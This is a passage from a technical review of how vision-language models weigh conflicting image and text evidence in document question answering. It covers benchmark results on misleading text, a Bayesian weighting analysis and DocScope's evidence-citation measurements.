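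Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, created such conflicts deliberately. They took 1,000 questions from DocVQA, along with questions about photographs, mathematics and websites. GPT-4o received each question with its correct answer and wrote a short description that supported a wrong one. The model under test then received the page, the false description and a warning that the text might contain errors. They also recorded the model's answers from the image alone and from the text alone, so that when the two differed they could tell which input the final answer followed. The last column below is the number of answers that matched the text, divided by the number that matched either the text or the image.

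| DocVQA | Accuracy, page only | Accuracy, page and false text | Share that followed the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 87.0% | 84.6% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 73.6% | 18% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.5% | 57.5% | 37% |
| Phi-3.5 | 78.2% | 50.5% | 41% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.4% | 38.2% | 52% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 64.0% | 15.1% | 83% |

Deng and colleagues call this "blind faith in text". The label suits LLaVA but not Claude Sonnet, which nearly always followed the page. Qwen2-VL-7B had the best accuracy with the page alone but lost 33 points when the false text was added, so a high score on clean inputs doesn't predict how a model handles a conflict.

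The false text also had an advantage because it was a short passage written to support one particular answer, while the model had to find the real answer somewhere on a full page. OCR errors are usually a wrong digit or a missing word in a long transcript. The figures therefore probably overstate how often a model would follow bad OCR output over a legible page.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separated the strength of the evidence from a model's bias. They reused the DocVQA conflicts and, under four conditions, measured the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the text answer's probability to the image answer's probability.

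1. With only the question, the log-odds give the model's starting preference, π₀.
2. With the text added, the change from π₀ is the strength of the text evidence, *e*ₜ.
3. With the image added instead, the change from π₀ is the strength of the image evidence, *e*ᵥ, which is normally negative because it favours the image's answer.
4. With both, the log-odds are the preference to be explained.

They then fitted a formula with two weights:

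preference = π₀ + βₜ*e*ₜ + βᵥ*e*ᵥ

If the text weight βₜ is larger than the image weight βᵥ, the model gives text more influence than its strength warrants. To test the formula, the researchers replaced random words in the passage, blurred the picture, or did both. They fitted the weights on cases with at most one damaged input, then used them to predict the model's preferences when both were damaged. The formula accounted for 69–86% of the variation in four open models' preferences. A rule that always followed the more convincing input did much worse, which suggests that the models combine the two inputs.

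| Undamaged inputs, DocVQA | Text evidence ÷ image evidence | Weight on text ÷ weight on image | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.36 | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.44 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Gemma3-4B | 1.58 | 0.96 | 1.52 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 1.86 | 0.65 | 1.21 |

When the product is above 1, text influences the answer more than the image does, before the starting preference is counted. Two of the four models give images clearly more weight, but in GLM-4.6V-Flash text still contributes more because the text evidence is so much stronger. Much of the apparent reliance on text therefore comes from how the test was written. On DocVQA, where the evidence is in small print, a light blur was enough to switch Qwen3.5-4B from the page's answer to the text's. The same conflict test could therefore find that a model favors text at low resolution and the page when it is sharp. Charts and tables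 may be especially sensitive, since *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) reports that visual damage reduces accuracy much more on them than on document-like pictures.

Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, paired 229 charts with written reports that gave a different answer to the same question, then damaged either the chart or the report. All six open models they measured moved away from a damaged chart more than from a damaged report. For example, heavy blur and noise on the chart moved Qwen2.5-VL-7B's preference 3.2 units towards the report, while heavy damage to the report moved it 1.8 units towards the chart. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed the same pattern in their answers.

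When the conflict was between a printed mathematics problem and the text of a different problem, five of the six open models instead reacted more to damaged text. The contrast remained when pictures of tables replaced the charts, so the bars and axes can't be its cause. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify the cause, because the two tests differ in several ways. The reports they used state the number outright, and their prompt demands a single answer, so this setup doesn't show whether a model would notice the contradiction and point it out.

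Their preference measure extends the yes-or-no margin to answers of any length by dividing each candidate answer's log-probability by its number of tokens and subtracting one result from the other. This margin favored the same input as the model's written answer in only 75.4% of 26,893 trials on the mathematics problems, so a shift in the margin alone is weak evidence about which answer a user would see.

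The order of the inputs can also affect a model's answers. Deng and colleagues found that models followed false text more when it came before the image, and *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) reports that swapping the order of conflicting evidence systematically changes models' judgments. A comparison that always puts extracted text before the page images, as Pottanigari and colleagues' combined input did, can't separate the effect of format from that of position.

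All of these conflicts are artificial. *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) acknowledges that edited conflicts differ from natural ones, and a model might detect an edit from a mismatched font or a stray edge. One way to check is to redraw a figure with its original values and see whether accuracy stays the same. If it does, the redrawing itself isn't changing the answers.

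### Correct answers with incomplete evidence

Another approach keeps the document unchanged and has the model show its evidence. *DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) requires models to return the pages they used, the coordinates of the relevant regions, the facts found there and the answer. The benchmark has 1,124 questions about 273 PDFs averaging 51 pages. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the questions, and the researchers discarded those that six strong models could answer without the document. Thirteen annotators supplied the answers and marked the evidence.

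Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best accuracy, at 78.9%. It usually found the right pages (an F1 of 87.6) but was much worse at marking the right regions (39.7). GPT-5.4 was best at marking regions (57.4) but less accurate overall (62.7%). Among GPT-5.4's correct answers, 29.1% came with a complete chain of evidence, 51.9% with a partly reliable one and 19.0% with a completely unreliable one. No other model had a higher share of complete chains.

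A missing chain doesn't prove that the model guessed. The model may have read the right cell but written the wrong coordinates, which is a separate skill, or it may have cited a copy of the fact that the annotators hadn't marked. A correct citation also doesn't prove that the answer came from the cited place, because a model can produce an answer first and find support for it afterwards. The 29% measures how often a user could verify a correct answer from the evidence supplied with it. Testing whether the answers depended on the cited regions would require masking those regions and any copies.

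Feng and colleagues also gave four models progressively more help, starting with the correct pages, then the correct regions, then the facts written out in words. The correct pages raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy by 4.1 points and Qwen3-VL-235B's by 11.6. The regions added little more. The written facts produced the largest gain for all four models, so the main obstacle was turning the page's contents into a correct statement. Even with every fact supplied, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 92.0% and Ministral3-8B 78.6%, so the remaining errors can't come from failing to see the page.
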